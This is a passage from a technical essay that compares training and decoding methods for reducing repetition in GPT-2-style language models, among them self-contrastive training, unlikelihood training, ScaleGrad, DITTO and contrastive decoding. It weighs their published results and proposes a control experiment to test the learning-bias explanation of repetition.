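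Suppose that after a certain kind of prefix, people repeat a word 60 per cent of the time and write one particular new word 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the checkpoint is perfectly calibrated, so it has no learning bias at all. Its odds for the repeat are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and with $\lambda = 4$ the penalty multiplies the new model's odds by 1.5⁴ whenever the new word comes next. If $y$ is the odds that the new model itself gives to the repeat, the upward and downward pushes balance when

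$$\frac{0.6}{1+y} = \frac{0.4\,y}{y + 1.5^{-4}}$$

The solution is $y = 0.85$, a probability of 0.46. The repeat drops from first to second place, so greedy decoding would stop choosing it, although it was the better guess and the checkpoint's probability was correct. If the checkpoint had overestimated the repeat at 0.80, the new model would have given it an even lower probability, 0.34. The method doesn't restore the true probability in either case, but it lowers the repeat's probability in both, so less repetition is the expected result with or without a learning bias.

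The "premature" checkpoint in the experiment has also had a lot of training. It is a fully pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned for one epoch on Wikitext-103, which is about 12,600 steps at Guan and Huang's batch size. It should be long past the highly repetitive early phase seen in the model trained from scratch.

### Results on two datasets

Guan and Huang compared four ways of training GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 and on WritingPrompts, a collection of short stories with the prompts that inspired them. The table gives the percentage of tokens in greedy output that had already occurred within the stated number of tokens.

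| Training | Wikitext-103, 16 tokens | Wikitext-103, 32 tokens | Wikitext-103, 128 tokens | WritingPrompts, 16 tokens | WritingPrompts, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.23 | 70.18 | 83.28 | 71.08 | 89.43 |
| Unlikelihood | 33.91 | 61.90 | 76.89 | 59.43 | 85.89 |
| ScaleGrad | 29.82 | 50.69 | 66.14 | 52.29 | 76.16 |
| Self-contrastive | 23.29 | 39.41 | 62.46 | 35.13 | 74.09 |
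| Written by people | 17.38 | 27.92 | 46.29 | 16.36 | 42.30 |

In the published version of the paper, repetition within 32 tokens is 42 points higher than in human text after ordinary training. After unlikelihood training, it is 61.90 per cent, or 34 points higher than in human text.

Self-contrastive training reduces repetition the most on both datasets, but it works better over short distances than long ones. On Wikitext-103, it closes three-quarters of the gap to human text within 16 tokens and just over half within 128. On WritingPrompts, it closes two-thirds of the gap within 16 tokens and one-third within 128. Guan and Huang report that the model can still fall into loops, which they attribute to small models' difficulty with long-range dependencies.

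With nucleus sampling, tuning $p$ brought all four models close to the human rate of repetition. Guan and Huang compared the resulting texts using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. Self-contrastive training scored 34.37 on Wikitext-103, against 21.09 for ordinary training, but the two were almost equal on WritingPrompts, at 89.84 and 88.54.

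The comparison favours the new method because Guan and Huang chose $\lambda$ to bring repetition within 64 tokens as close as possible to the human rate, but ran unlikelihood training and ScaleGrad at the strengths their inventors had recommended. They also trained each model only once and used no human judges.

The test on golden prefixes bears more directly on the cause. Judging from the accuracy figures, about 36 per cent of top predictions were repetitive after self-contrastive training, slightly below the 38 per cent in human text, whereas ordinary training had left an excess of 11 points. The model predicted a repeat half as often where the actual token was new, but it also missed 26 per cent of the real repeats, up from 13 per cent. The excess on golden prefixes had disappeared, yet the greedy output was still far more repetitive than human text, so a bias in single predictions can't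 be the only cause of the repetition.

### Penalties without an early checkpoint

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a term to the loss that penalises any probability given to wrong repeats:

$$L_t = -\log P(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c} \log\bigl(1 - P(c)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the tokens in the context, except the actual next token. In the three-token example with $\alpha = 1$, the gradient on the repeated word doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

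*Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) introduces ScaleGrad, which multiplies the probability of every new token by a constant $\gamma$ during training, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. At the usual setting of 0.2, this is the same as adding 1.61 to the logit of every token already in the context. The model learns with this repetition bonus but generates without it, so a model that would otherwise have been perfectly calibrated, with a repetition mass of 0.50, would end up at 0.17.

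In the three-token example, ScaleGrad raises the gradient on the repeated word to 0.71. The three methods push the repeated word down with strengths of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.999, and their reductions in repetition follow the same order in Guan and Huang's results. Self-contrastive training may have worked best simply because its penalty was strongest. ScaleGrad uses no checkpoint, but it achieved 64 per cent of self-contrastive training's reduction in repetition within 16 tokens on Wikitext-103 and 82 per cent within 128.

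A strong enough penalty can push repetition below the human rate. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a loss that lowers the logits of the previous 60 tokens relative to that of the actual next token. The method uses no earlier model. In greedy output, the share of repeated single tokens fell to 22.09 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent in human text.

Correcting a real excess of repetition should also help a model predict human text, but most of these penalties make its predictions worse. Perplexity on Wikitext-103 rose from 25.64 to 26.91 with unlikelihood training, from 13.24 to 14.20 in Lin and colleagues' test of ScaleGrad, and from 18.01 to 18.72 with the loss from Jiang and colleagues. The models may still have overestimated repetition without the penalties. If a single repetition bonus is slightly too high, lowering it makes predictions worse than before only when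 the correction is more than about twice the error. The rise in perplexity therefore suggests that the penalties are much larger than any average error they correct. Guan and Huang don't report their self-contrastive model's perplexity on human text, which would be the most informative number for their account.

### Less repetitive output with the same predictions on human text

Welleck and colleagues also developed a version of unlikelihood training for generated text. The model continues a human-written prefix by greedy decoding, and the loss penalises tokens that belong to a repeated four-token sequence. In GPT-2 medium, this reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences from 46.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 4.2 per cent. But when the model predicted each next token from human-written text, the share of repetitive top predictions was 61.2 per cent before and 61.3 per cent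 after, compared with 40.7 per cent in human text.

Self-contrastive training had the opposite effect, removing the excess on golden prefixes but leaving much of the repetition in the output. Repetitive top predictions on human text are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for highly repetitive greedy output. This is a serious problem for the learning-bias account, which explains repetition in generated text by a preference that already exists on golden prefixes.

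A further experiment shows that a remedy can work even if it has little in common with the cause. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10 per cent of the tokens their 16-layer transformer generated, instead of targeting repeated sequences. Repeated four-token sequences in greedy output fell from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent, about three-fifths of the reduction from penalising actual repeats. Looping text consists mostly of repeats, so a random penalty often falls on one. When they penalised 90 per cent of the tokens, repetition stayed about the same, at 43.4 per cent.

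### Training against repeated sentences

Xu and colleagues designed their method, DITTO, to counter self-reinforcement. They take a sentence from the training text, repeat it until it fills the model's context, and train the model to halve the probability of each token from one copy to the next. If $P_n$ is a token's probability in the $n$th copy, the loss is

$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - |P_n - 0.5\,P_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

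If the model assigns "oranges" a probability of 0.4 in one copy of "I love oranges", the loss is lowest when it assigns the word 0.2 in the next copy. Half of the training steps use this artificial, repeated text, and the other half use ordinary text so that the model can still learn when repetition is useful.

After 10,000 extra training steps with the penalty, the share of repeated sentences in greedy output had fallen from 14.50 to 2.85 per cent, and that of repeated four-token sequences from 44.2 to 22.0 per cent. Perplexity on human text improved from 25.68 to 24.33. This suggests that training can reduce sentence loops without removing useful repetition, though Xu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same extra steps without the penalty.

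When Xu and colleagues fed the DITTO model repeated sentences, the probability of another copy fell rapidly instead of rising. Models trained with unlikelihood or ScaleGrad still showed self-reinforcement. Yet the one trained with both versions of unlikelihood repeated only 0.05 per cent of its sentences, far fewer than the DITTO model. It rarely entered a loop, even though it would have reinforced one. A remedy can therefore work at the start of a loop or during it, and we can't infer from success at either point why the model first tended to repeat. DITTO's results fit the self-reinforcement account best but are also compatible with a learning bias that produces the first repeat.

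### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Contrastive decoding applies a similar idea without any training. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compare a large model, the expert, with a small one, the amateur. They score each token by

$$\log \frac{P_{\text{expert}}(v)}{P_{\text{amateur}}(v)}$$

and search for the continuation with the highest total score. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top prediction are eligible, because the ratio can otherwise favour nonsense.

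Suppose the expert gives the repeated word "whales" a probability of 0.30 and "animals" 0.25, while the amateur, a smaller model, gives them 0.45 and 0.10. "Whales" then scores −0.41 and "animals" 0.92, so the method chooses "animals". Both models give the repeated word a high probability, but the smaller model gives it a higher one.

With a 13-billion-parameter expert and a 125-million-parameter amateur, the method raised a diversity score for Wikipedia continuations from 0.03 to 0.91, where 1 means that no sequence of two to four tokens occurs twice. Nucleus sampling scored 0.92. The amateur was a fully trained model with less capacity, not an early checkpoint, so its errors may come from patterns it could never learn, as in the star-graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues, rather than patterns it hadn't learned yet.

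The choice of amateur still matters. Using the same model in both roles left the text highly repetitive, while a simple model based on three-word sequences produced poor text because its errors were too unlike the expert's. Li and colleagues also point out that penalizing repeated phrases directly is a special case of contrastive decoding, in which the amateur only counts the word sequences in the text so far.

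Li and colleagues suggested contrasting early and late checkpoints as future work. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) found that a partially trained amateur worked better than a fully trained one, which is some evidence that early checkpoints make particularly useful contrasts. But the tests measured reasoning, and excessive repetition was rare. In a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, it was the main error in four answers with greedy decoding and three with contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding did reduce copying from the question. A copy of the expert with a deliberately poor prompt could also serve as the amateur, so the useful differences don't have to come from early training.

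### The missing control

Guan and Huang used a premature checkpoint of the same model because other models "may have different biases". For the same reason, another model would have been a good control. Researchers could fine-tune a finished GPT-2 on repetitive text until it predicts wrong repeats as often as the premature checkpoint does, then use it in the same training procedure. If this model reduced repetition just as well and did no more harm to predictions of human text, the success of self-contrastive training would not be evidence for a learning bias. If the premature checkpoint did better on both measures, it would probably contain information about errors left over from early training.

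The two versions would need separately tuned penalties. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) analyses a similar choice in diffusion models, which generate images or other data by gradually removing noise. In its idealised setting, a checkpoint and the finished model have learned partly from the same examples, and the random effects of those examples cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The difference is therefore smaller than it would be between two independently trained models, and needs more weight to have the same effect. Using the same $\lambda$ for both versions could make the early checkpoint look worse than it is.

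Recent methods use weak models in a similar way, but mostly outside ordinary language modelling. *SWIFT* (2026) trains a weak image model, freezes it and uses its predictions to shift the main model's training target. As in self-contrastive training, only the main model remains after training. Images contain no repeated words, so the idea of learning from the contrast with a weaker model applies beyond repetition.

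*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) comes closer to the learning-bias account. It steers text diffusion models away from the predictions of their own early checkpoints. This worked only with a checkpoint from before the model's output entropy began to rise. The paper hypothesizes that this steering pulls the model away from that early, low-variety state. For image models, however, a checkpoint from 30,000 steps into a 100,000-step run is a reasonable choice.

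If something similar held for GPT-2, the results of self-contrastive training should also depend on when the checkpoint was taken. Guan and Huang report results for only one checkpoint, taken after pretraining had finished. Repeating the experiment with checkpoints from the first few hundred steps of pretraining, and tuning $\lambda$ for each, would show whether a checkpoint from the repetitive early phase provides a better contrast than one taken after that phase.
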